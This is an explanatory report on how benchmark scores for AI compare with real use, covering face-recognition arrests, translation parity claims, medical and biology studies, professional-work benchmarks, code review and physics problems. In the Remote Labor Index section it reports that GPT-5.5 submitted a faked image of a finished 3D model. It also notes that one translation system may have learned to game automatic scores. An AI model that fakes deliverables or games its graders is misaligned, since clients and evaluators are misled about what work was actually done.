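Those participants knew that the right person might be absent and had no reason to prefer one candidate, but an investigator may already have a suspect's name. According to a letter from the ACLU (2026), an alert based on face recognition suggested Kimberlee Williams to a bank's investigator in a Maryland fraud case. The investigator compared her arrest photographs with the bank's surveillance stills and told the police that they showed a match. An investigator who starts with the software's suggestion may judge the photographs differently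 from one who sees them without it.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) measured this influence in *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*. They asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some saw each pair with a label saying a computer had judged the faces to be the same person or different people. Others saw the same labels attributed to a human, and a control group saw no prior decision. The labels shifted ratings by a full step on the response scale. Labels attributed to a computer had no more effect than those attributed to a human, even though the volunteers trusted human identifications less.

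The labels changed how much similarity the volunteers required before calling two faces a match, but not how well they could tell same-person pairs from different-person pairs. Suppose a reviewer working alone accepts 70 percent of true matches and 20 percent of lookalikes. If a "same person" label lowers the reviewer's threshold by half a standard deviation, the reviewer will accept about 85 percent of true matches and 37 percent of lookalikes, and so will be more likely to agree with the machine whether or not it is right.

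This is a serious problem for a check that exists to catch the machine's errors. Telling reviewers to pay closer attention may not help, since the labels had not made the volunteers less attentive. Hiding the score and the software's decision until the reviewer has recorded an opinion would address the cause more directly. Howard and colleagues studied ordinary volunteers judging single pairs, so the effect on a trained analyst working through a list could be larger or smaller.

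### Faulty software or faulty procedure

Insufficiently accurate software is one explanation for the wrongful arrests. Most known victims are Black, which fits the higher false match rates many algorithms have for Black people, although differences in whom the police search for could produce the same pattern. Better algorithms would rank the culprit first more often. Software that reliably reported when nobody in the gallery was a good match would help even more, since it would spare innocent people when the culprit is absent.

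Police and vendors put more weight on procedure, saying that a match is a lead and that arresting someone because of it alone is misuse. Techdirt's *Ohio Judge* notes that vendors often instruct police in their terms to treat matches only as starting points. Florence's police had such a policy when Kilmer applied for the warrant. According to the complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, an officer in Reno testified in January 2026 that the arrest of a man named Killinger had required corroboration and that there was none.

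Face recognition searches help solve crimes when police treat the results as leads. New York's police made 2,878 arrests from face recognition in the first five years they used it, and police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A lead can be useful even if it is usually wrong. If one search in three names the culprit and a phone call can rule out the wrong matches, the police save a lot of work with little harm to anyone. Detectives also follow tips from the public and eyewitness accounts, which can be mistaken too, so a fair comparison would be with those methods. The arrest figure is not enough to make that comparison, because it does not show how many of these people the police would have found anyway.

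The three arrests described in most detail here partly support the procedural explanation. Williams's line-up added no independent evidence. Before making the other two arrests, police could have looked for the bank records that cleared Lipps and the proof of whereabouts that cleared Osorio. But such checks would work less well than the known cases suggest, because people with good alibis are the most likely to prove that the police were wrong. For someone with no alibi, the only protection may be an analyst who rejects the match.

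A written rule is also weak evidence of what officers do. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) summarises a *Washington Post* investigation which found that officers often arrested the software's most likely match without first investigating as required. Guariglia's organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, concludes that governments should ban police use of face recognition. The investigation shows that some departments break their rules, but not whether departments that enforce them make fewer wrongful arrests. Dillon's lawsuit asks for enforceable safeguards, including image-quality review, supervisor approval and rules for line-ups that follow a match, according to Law Commentary's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Linked to Facial Recognition Search*.

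The two explanations are hard to separate because each part of the process changes the errors of the next. The Federation of American Scientists argues that adding a human check is not enough, since the software is often more accurate than people and makes its errors on the most difficult faces. It treats face recognition as a combination of software, human judgment and organisational practice. On that view, the error rate that matters to the public is how often the whole process accuses innocent people, and separate tests of the algorithm and the analyst cannot measure that.

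Suppose, in the earlier example, that the culprit is in the gallery half the time. In 100 searches, the top candidate is innocent in 55, and the analyst accepts about 12 of those people. If witnesses then picked each of them from a line-up by chance, one time in six, about two innocent people would remain under suspicion. If their resemblance to the culprit led witnesses to pick them half the time, about six would. In the second case, multiplying the error rates of the separate steps, as if the mistakes were independent, would understate the number of innocent suspects threefold. To measure the real figure, testers would have to run staged cases through the whole process, including some in which the culprit is missing from the gallery, and count the innocent people whom officers would have arrested.

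## Exam scores and real use of language models: translation, medicine and biology

In March 2018, Microsoft researchers reported that their software translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Like the face recognition results of 2014 and 2015, the claim was based on a careful measurement and a standard test. Within months, two other groups had professional translators rate the same translations, and both found the human versions better.

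### Microsoft's test of Chinese news

Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, took their sentences from the 2,001 used in the 2017 edition of the yearly translation contest run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Bilingual crowd workers, hired online, saw one Chinese sentence at a time with one English translation, and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The sentences came in random order, without the rest of the article. The researchers included damaged translations to catch inattentive workers, and rescaled each worker's scores so that harsh and lenient raters counted equally.

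| Translation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best system | 69.0 |
| **Human, from scratch, commissioned by Microsoft** | 68.5 |
| **Human, correcting Google Translate** | 67.3 |
| **Human, supplied by WMT** | 62.1 |
| Google Translate | 54.1 |

The difference between the first two rows was not statistically significant. Hassan and colleagues define human parity as the lack of a significant difference between the scores of machine and human translations, so their system met the definition. They add that parity does not mean the translations are free of errors, and they do not claim that the result extends to other languages or subjects.

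Their definition has a weakness, because a small test can miss a real difference. Suppose raters prefer the human translation 55 percent of the time. In a test with 100 comparisons, a split of 55 to 45 is not significant, since chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. In a test with 1,000 comparisons, a split of 550 to 450 is clearly significant. The machine would therefore have parity in the first test but not in the second, even though its translations were equally good in both.

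Microsoft collected at least 1,827 ratings of each system, so the size of the test was not the main problem. The choice of human translation mattered more. The system tied with the translation Microsoft had commissioned but beat the one WMT supplied by about seven points. How much of the text the raters saw also mattered, because some mistakes can't be detected from a single sentence.

### Whole articles instead of single sentences

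Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, recruited professional translators who averaged nearly 14 years of experience. The translators saw the machine and human versions side by side and chose the better one or called a tie. Each judged some single sentences and some whole articles averaging about eight sentences. Four translators compared the versions for accuracy against the Chinese text, and four others compared the quality of the English without seeing the Chinese.

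| What the raters compared | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| English, single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| English, whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

The first row matches Microsoft's result. Even professionals had no significant preference between the human and machine translations when they judged the accuracy of isolated sentences, so replacing the crowd workers did not by itself overturn the claim. It was overturned when the professionals saw whole articles. They then favoured the human translation in 104 of the 178 accuracy ratings that were not ties, a split that chance would produce only about 3 times in 100. They also preferred the English of the human translations, whether they saw isolated sentences or whole articles.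 Microsoft had not asked its workers to make that comparison.

In one six-sentence article about a new app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while Microsoft's software called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". The software translated each sentence separately, so it could not keep names consistent. A test in which raters judge isolated sentences could not detect that failure.

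### News that was never Chinese

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found another problem in the test set. Only half of its sentences came from news originally written in Chinese. The WMT organisers had taken the rest from English news and had people translate it into Chinese, so Microsoft's software was turning it back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing. In samples of equal length, the ratio of different words to total words was 13 percent higher in the original Chinese than in the translated Chinese.

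Two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers ranked three translations of each sentence. They saw the sentences in their original order, along with the Chinese sentences before and after each one. Toral and colleagues converted the rankings to scores with TrueSkill, which gives a higher score to whatever wins more comparisons against strong opponents.

| Original language of the text | Human | Microsoft | Google |
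|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.94 | 1.20 | −3.14 |
| English | 0.77 | 1.06 | −1.83 |

Human translators beat Microsoft's system by a statistically significant margin on text originally written in Chinese. Microsoft's system led on text that had started in English, but the difference was not statistically significant. It was still far better than Google's system on both kinds of text.

Toral and colleagues then separated the two kinds of text in the ratings from Microsoft's own crowd workers. The human translation led by about 5 points out of 100 on sentences first written in Chinese but had no lead on the others. The average had hidden a human advantage on real Chinese news, much as an overall accuracy figure for face recognition can hide a high error rate for one group. The 5-point lead was of borderline statistical significance in an analysis of all the ratings and significant in one limited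 to original Chinese. This reanalysis is stronger evidence than the new rankings, which came from only five people, because it uses Microsoft's own raters and method.

Expertise may also have mattered. For text originally written in Chinese, the two professionals ranked the human translation well above the machine's, while the other three raters showed no significant preference. The professionals also agreed with each other more often than the other raters did. But with so few people in each group, some of the difference could come from the individuals rather than their training.

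### The quality of the human translation

The two groups later worked together on *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). For that paper, one bilingual researcher checked machine and human translations of 150 sentences for errors without knowing who or what had produced them. The researcher found at least one error in 118 of the machine's sentences and in 81 of those by Microsoft's human translator.

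They also ordered a second professional translation, heavily edited to make the English read well. It had errors in 103 of the sentences, often because it left out information. Professional raters did not find it significantly more accurate than the machine's version, even when they read whole articles. If Microsoft had used this translation as its human baseline, the re-evaluation of accuracy might have upheld the parity claim.

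A larger reversal followed at WMT, where a system had outscored the human translation from English into Czech in 2018. In 2019, the organisers used only texts originally written in English and let raters see the surrounding document, and the human translation was significantly better than the same system's. The test texts also changed between the two years, so the new rules may not explain the whole reversal.

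### Machine translation in 2025 and 2026

Machines have since caught up with much ordinary professional translation, though not in every language. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined WMT evaluations in which annotators marked individual errors. The human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. The exception in the earlier years was Chinese to English, the pair in Microsoft's claim, where the human translation came 12th of 16 in 2023. Annotators found errors in 87 percent of that translation's segments, so a system could beat it without being as good as a skilled translator.

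For the 2025 contest, the organisers deliberately chose difficult texts, again originally written in the source language, and had professional annotators judge the translations in the context of whole documents. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that human translations reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs that included them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model from Google, reached it in 14 of 16 pairs. The table gives scores out of 100 for some of the pairs.

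| Language pair | Human | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 83.8 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 |

Gemini scored 9.8 and ranked significantly ahead of the human translation into Maasai, a language spoken in Kenya. Kocmi and colleagues call the translations into Maasai largely unusable. Either the human translation was very poor or the annotators' scores were unreliable, and matching the human translation is not an achievement in either case.

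The results for the major languages are more persuasive because the evaluation used professional raters, documents and original texts, the conditions that had favoured human translators in 2018. Kocmi and colleagues caution that the human translations may not have gone through the checks that a published book or a sworn legal translation would. The annotators' taste in style may also have affected the scores. WMT did not include Chinese-to-English translation that year, so it did not directly repeat Microsoft's comparison.

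Automatic scores were a poor substitute for these raters. The system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on automatic scores in all but one language pair, but human raters placed it considerably lower. Its developers had used automatic scoring programs in training, which may have taught it to produce translations that score well on those programs rather than ones that readers prefer.

Human translators did better in the 2026 ratings. *In the Blind* (2026), which recalculates those ratings for 16 language pairs, ranks human translation from scratch first. Only six of the pairs included human translations, so the overall ranking partly compares systems on different material. People correcting machine output ranked eighth when every rated passage had equal weight, but second when every document had equal weight. Weighting by document makes speech count for much more, because each spoken document was a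 single passage, while a software document had up to 37.

The ranking of human and machine translation still depends on the rater. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used a language model as the judge, which on average ranked corrected machine output first and human translation from scratch in the middle. One explanation its developers offer is that the AI judge penalises the freer wording of translations written from scratch. The human ratings fit that explanation, although the two rankings cover different sets of language pairs.

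### Medical advice with a patient at the keyboard

Whether machine translation appeared to match human translators depended on the raters, the texts and the human baseline. In medicine, results changed most when the test included a user. An exam question supplies the relevant facts, but a patient has to decide which facts to mention and how to interpret the reply.

Bean, Payne and colleagues measured the difference in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, a 2025 preprint that later appeared in *Nature Medicine*. They recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave them medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. Three each used a different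 language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people who used language models chose the right action no more often than the control group. They were worse at naming medical conditions, which the control group did correctly 47 percent of the time.

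The models and the scenarios were the same in both rows, so the fall from 95 percent to about a third came from the interaction with users. Part of the fall occurred because people often left out important symptoms. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of the conversations, but participants included only about half of those suggestions in their final answers. Language models playing the patients got better results than real people did, so a simulated test would have understated the problem.

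The participants were not ill, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully or read the advice more carefully. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The study is therefore weak evidence of how accurate today's products are, but good evidence that a model's score alone cannot predict how well its users will do.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model that outperforms them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American doctors worked through written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, not a statistically significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. As in police face searches, the combined performance of the person and the software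 is what matters.

Studies in working clinics have been more favourable to AI. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an AI assistant and others did not. The assistant, built on an OpenAI model, checked the notes during a visit and warned of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. Clinicians did not have to ask the assistant the right question, which may partly explain why it helped them more than GPT-4 had helped the American doctors. However, their patients were not significantly more likely to report feeling better, and OpenAI took part in the study.

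*An LLM Chatbot to Facilitate Primary-to-Specialist Care Transitions*, by Tao, Zhou and colleagues, reports a 2026 trial in China that randomly assigned 2,069 patients to see a specialist with or without first talking to a chatbot, which prepared a summary for the doctor. Consultations were 29 percent shorter for patients who had used the chatbot on their own, at 3.1 minutes instead of 4.4, and doctors rated the coordination of care more highly. The trial did not test whether the chatbot can diagnose as well as a doctor.

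### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Models have also outscored specialists on written questions about laboratory work. Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) built the *Virology Capabilities Test* from 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions matched to their own specialities, with access to the internet. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent and did better than 94 percent of the experts.

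Both scores are so low because each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it selects all the true ones and no others. Someone with a 75 percent chance of judging each of five statements correctly would get the whole question right only 24 percent of the time. The model clearly outscored the experts on this test, but their score of 22 percent does not mean that they fail to solve four-fifths of the problems in their own laboratories.

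Two studies published in February 2026 tested whether beginners can get this kind of knowledge from models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners did computer-based tasks with either language models or ordinary internet access only. The models raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. On many of the tests, beginners with models came close to experts or to the models working alone, and sometimes did better. The exception was a virology test with long written answers, on which beginners scored about the same with or without models. Beginners in this study gained far more from the models than the participants in the medical study did, so users can sometimes make good use of a model's knowledge.

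The gain was much less clear when beginners had to do the work by hand. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 beginners to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The groups started with similar laboratory experience, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale. The main outcome was whether participants completed a core set of tasks. Four of those with models did (5.2 percent), as did five of those without (6.6 percent), and the difference was not significant.

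The trial could easily have missed a useful benefit from the models, because only nine people completed the core tasks. Treating "no significant difference" as "no difference" would repeat the weakness in Microsoft's definition of parity. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, although none of those differences was significant either. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a moderate hindrance and a large benefit.

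The virology test and the laboratory trial made different comparisons, so their results are compatible. The virology test compared a model's written answers with those of experts. The trial compared the finished laboratory work of beginners who had models with that of beginners who did not. Neither study tested whether a beginner with a model can do an expert's job.

The trial used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. These may help beginners more in the laboratory, but higher scores on written questions would not be enough to show that. Researchers would need to repeat the trial with current models, and with more participants or easier tasks so that more than a handful of people finish.

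## Claims that AI does professional work at human level, 2025 and 2026

Claims about translation and medical advice each covered one kind of work, but by 2025 AI companies were comparing their models with professionals in dozens of occupations at once. In November 2026, OpenAI promised "professional outputs that match industry standards" in a heading of *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Two large tests of AI on professional work, both published in October 2025, seemed to contradict each other. In OpenAI's GDPval, experts rated the best model's work at least as good as a professional's in almost half of comparisons. In the Remote Labor Index, run by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, the best AI system completed 2.5 percent of projects to a standard a paying client would accept.

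### Office tasks and freelance projects

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. These were chosen because they involve mostly computer work and pay the most in total wages within the nine sectors that each produce more than 5 percent of US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the expert's finished product. The average task takes an expert seven hours.

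The published scores cover 220 of the tasks. Another expert from the same occupation sees the request and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and ranks them. Each model attempted every task three times, and three people graded each attempt, which gives 1,980 comparisons per model. If the model's work wins W comparisons, ties T and loses L, then

win-or-tie rate = (W + T) / (W + T + L)

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate, 47.6 percent. Graders preferred the human expert's work in the other 52.4 percent of comparisons.

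Ties count in the model's favour, so a rate of 50 percent does not mean that the model has equalled the experts. If a fifth of comparisons were ties, a model exactly as good as the experts would win 40 percent, lose 40 percent and score 60 percent.

Two expert graders gave the same verdict only 71 percent of the time. Some graders could probably guess which work came from a machine, because OpenAI's models used many dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

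OpenAI's models improved roughly linearly on GDPval up to 2025. According to an October 2026 EconoTimes report, OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on 240 whole projects, mostly from freelancers who sold copies of past work. The work includes architecture, product design, video, games and data analysis. Half the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours. The AI system receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it.

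The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94 percent of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliable judgment than it seems. Two people who each passed 2.5 percent of projects at random would agree on 95 percent of them, because both would fail nearly everything.

Scores have risen quickly since:

| Date | System | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
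| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, as reported by the technology site The Decoder. Anthropic published the November comparison, which Hinchcliffe (2026) summarises in *The Looming Labor Cliff*. The top score grew more than sixteenfold in about a year, so the 2.5 percent figure is now as out of date as a 2019 error rate for face recognition.

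The test procedure changed along with the models. In the July test, a second AI agent checked each piece of work against the brief and sent it back for repairs until it found no more faults or the money ran out, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project and the other models $50. Fable 5 attempted only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls interrupted the test. If it had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6 percent, still well ahead of the other models.

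The software around a model can change its score as much as a new model can. EconoTimes reported that on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the organisers' standard set-up and 99.9 percent with an adapter.

The Center for AI Safety also tried using AI in place of its human evaluators. The AI evaluators scored GPT-5.5 nearly three times too high and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked picture of the finished object, which an evaluator could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape.

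### Why the scores differed

The two papers came out in the same month, so progress in AI does not explain the gap between 47.6 and 2.5 percent. Missing information does not explain it either, since both tests supplied everything needed to do the job. Both tests also left out work that requires talking to a client or colleague.

GDPval differs from the collection of Mazeika and colleagues partly in the kind of work it covers. They describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. They accept that models are close to human level on these tasks, but argue that this shows how much AI could help a worker, not whether it could finish a project alone. Their collection has much more design, audio and video work, which the models of 2025 were poorly equipped to do.

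GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also differ in scoring. In GDPval, flawed work can win if the expert's is worse or looks less polished, and Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on layout and appearance. An evaluator for the Remote Labor Index must also decide whether a client would accept the work, so a building plan that is useless because it has a missing wall might fail even if it looks better than the freelancer's.

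Length may matter most. Suppose a project has five parts, the client rejects it if any part is bad, and the AI does each part acceptably 47.6 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that the whole project succeeds is

0.476⁵ ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 percent

This is almost the same as the score on the Remote Labor Index. The match is a coincidence, since real projects do not have five equal parts, but the arithmetic shows that a system can equal professionals on nearly half of short tasks and still fail almost every long one. The same arithmetic makes the success rate on long projects rise suddenly. To complete 41.3 percent of five-part projects, a system needs to get each part right about 84 percent of the time, so less than a doubling of the success rate on each part would produce the sixteenfold rise.

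A year later, a test based on one employer's own work gave a higher figure than either, though it measured something different. For *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, gave models jobs that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, satisfied an average of 65 percent of the marking scheme. This does not mean they finished 65 percent of the jobs, because a report missing a third of what its editor requires may need a lot of further work. The test was also small, with six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch concluded that AI could not yet automate its jobs.

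### Code that passes the tests

Software is convenient to benchmark because a computer can check the answer. SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known coding benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model writes a change to the code, and the problem counts as solved if the changed program passes a set of automated tests. But the maintainers who decide which changes a project includes also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves everything else working.

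To measure how much this matters, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 AI-written changes covering 95 of the problems. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. They did not know whether a person or a machine had written each change.

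The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human changes, although all of them had already gone into the real software. This shows how much the verdict depends on the reviewer. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a model with a 34 percent acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50 percent.

Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models scored 24 percentage points lower on average under human review than under the automated tests. Some rejections were for style, but in others the change did not fix the problem or broke something else.

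The adjustment is uncertain because it is based on 47 human changes. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be from about 55 to 81 percent. A model that scored 34 percent would have an adjusted score of 62 percent at the low end of that range and 42 percent at the high end. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty, but the gap is too large for this uncertainty to explain all of it.

The study expanded on an earlier METR comparison, which covered one model and 18 tasks and used METR's own staff as reviewers. The results are not directly comparable because the earlier tasks were much bigger. A typical human solution to those tasks changed more than 500 lines of code, compared with about 17 in the new study.

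METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer normally gets comments from the maintainers and tries again. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. Newer models have since overtaken all five.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI has pointed out that developers write tests to check one particular solution, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. METR checked for this by having maintainers review changes that had failed the tests, and found a valid change for only 1 of 27 problems. On SWE-bench Verified, at least, the tests were much more often too lenient than too strict.

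Code that needs revision can still save the user time. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that a new experiment had become unreliable, partly because more developers declined to take part if they had to work without AI. Based on conversations with participants, METR thought it likely that AI now sped developers up more than it had a year earlier.

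### Right once and right every time

A professional has to be dependable as well as capable. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models are dependable, using 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers asked the models each question several times.

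The five best of 18 models answered between 96 and 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer every variant in a group correctly on every repeat, these five averaged 86 percent. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 percent (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). All five could solve at least something in every group, so they lacked consistency. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved reading a picture, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

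These figures probably overstate how often the models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues built each group around a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Megvii's developers similarly showed people only the faces that their system had failed on. Kelly and colleagues also chose tasks that a majority of people can do, which is a lower standard than getting every variant right every time, since people sometimes miscount mugs too.

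The gap between good average scores and dependable scores is wider on harder work. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) ran seven coding models five times on each of about 100 programming tasks in codebases the models had not seen. Only 26 of the 699 model-task combinations earned full marks on every run. The two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had different strengths, and their scores differed by at least 40 points on 14 tasks. A company that chose between them by average score could easily have chosen the wrong one for its own code.

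### How small error rates add up

Many jobs consist of a series of steps that all have to be right. If each step succeeds with probability p, and mistakes on different steps are independent, the chance of completing n steps without a mistake is

pⁿ

If every step must succeed and errors are independent, a system with a 97 percent success rate per step would complete about 54 percent of 20-step tasks (0.97²⁰). It would fail almost half of them despite seeming nearly perfect on single questions.

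| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 86% | 54% | 5% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

When accuracy is already high, a small gain on a benchmark can therefore greatly increase the share of long tasks completed. Raising accuracy per step from 97 to 99 percent raises the share of 20-step tasks completed from 54 to 82 percent.

Real mistakes are seldom independent, so 54 percent is only one possibility. If the system misunderstands 3 percent of tasks and gets every step in them wrong, but makes no other mistakes, it gets 97 percent of steps right and completes 97 percent of tasks. If instead no two mistakes fall in the same task, and each task has 20 steps, then 60 percent of tasks contain a mistake and only 40 percent are completed. An accuracy of 97 percent per step is therefore compatible with completing anywhere from 40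 to 97 percent of tasks, and only a test of whole tasks can narrow the range.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) measures how a model's mistakes cluster. It puts each question to the model in several wordings and counts the questions that the model answers correctly in all of them, in some and in none. Two models with 70 percent accuracy can have very different counts. A user could learn when to rely on a model that always answers the same 70 percent of questions correctly, but not when to rely on one that answers every question correctly in 70 percent of its wordings.

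A single mistake can also affect several answers. In a set of linked physics problems, the Chinese model GLM 5.3 got a sign wrong early in its analysis, and the error carried through to the later answers. Scoring each of those answers separately counts the same error several times.

Checking for mistakes raises the completion rate. If the system, or a person supervising it, corrects four out of five mistakes before the next step, the failure rate per step falls from 3 to 0.6 percent, and the share of 20-step tasks completed rises from 54 to 89 percent. The reviewing agent in the Remote Labor Index may have helped for this reason. Checking works only if the checker notices the mistakes, and a second copy of the same model may miss the same ones as the first.

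### Forty-nine calculations out of fifty

The strongest evidence for a human-level claim in this period comes from theoretical physics. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for unpublished problems from current research, each with a definite answer that nobody could guess or look up. A world expert in the right field would need about a day or less to solve a typical problem, and experts in neighbouring fields would need much longer. The researchers added specific values to the algebraic problems so that a program could mark the numerical answers.

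| Model | Correct with web access | Correct without web access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

GPT-6 Astra's answers cost an average of $2.33 per problem, and it had no human help beyond the question. It missed one problem, which no model solved. That problem gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it, but the intended answer depended on a loose reading of the question's terms.

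At first, Astra appeared to have made several more mistakes. When the researchers took these back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the human solutions, and in every case Astra's answer matched the corrected one. Wrong labels had also limited scores on Labeled Faces in the Wild, but here leading experts had made the errors in their own fields. The comparison between Astra and the specialists is rough, because the specialists were not sitting a test and may have worked quickly. Any mistake that Astra and a specialist both made would also have gone unnoticed.

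Other work suggests that faulty grading has hidden some of AI's progress in physics. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts regrade leading benchmarks and found broken evaluations and scores close to the maximum.

Because the test had fifty problems and was run once, a score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate from about 90 percent to more than 99. Astra may have ranked above Opus by chance, but chance could not explain both models doing this kind of calculation at an expert's level.

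Chandra and colleagues qualify the claim. A physicist must first find a question worth asking and turn it into a calculation, and often has to replace a hopeless problem with an easier one that is still interesting. In their experience, which they say they cannot quantify, current models are poor at both. They offer this as a possible reason why AI had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on its own, although it had solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem.

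### Where a benchmark score carries over

Mathematics and the physics problems both have fully specified questions, and anyone can check the answers by the same standard that the eventual user will apply. A computer-verified proof is as valid outside the test as in it. Code that passes automated tests only partly meets this condition, because maintainers apply their own standards too. A freelance design meets it even less, because the final test is whether a client will pay.

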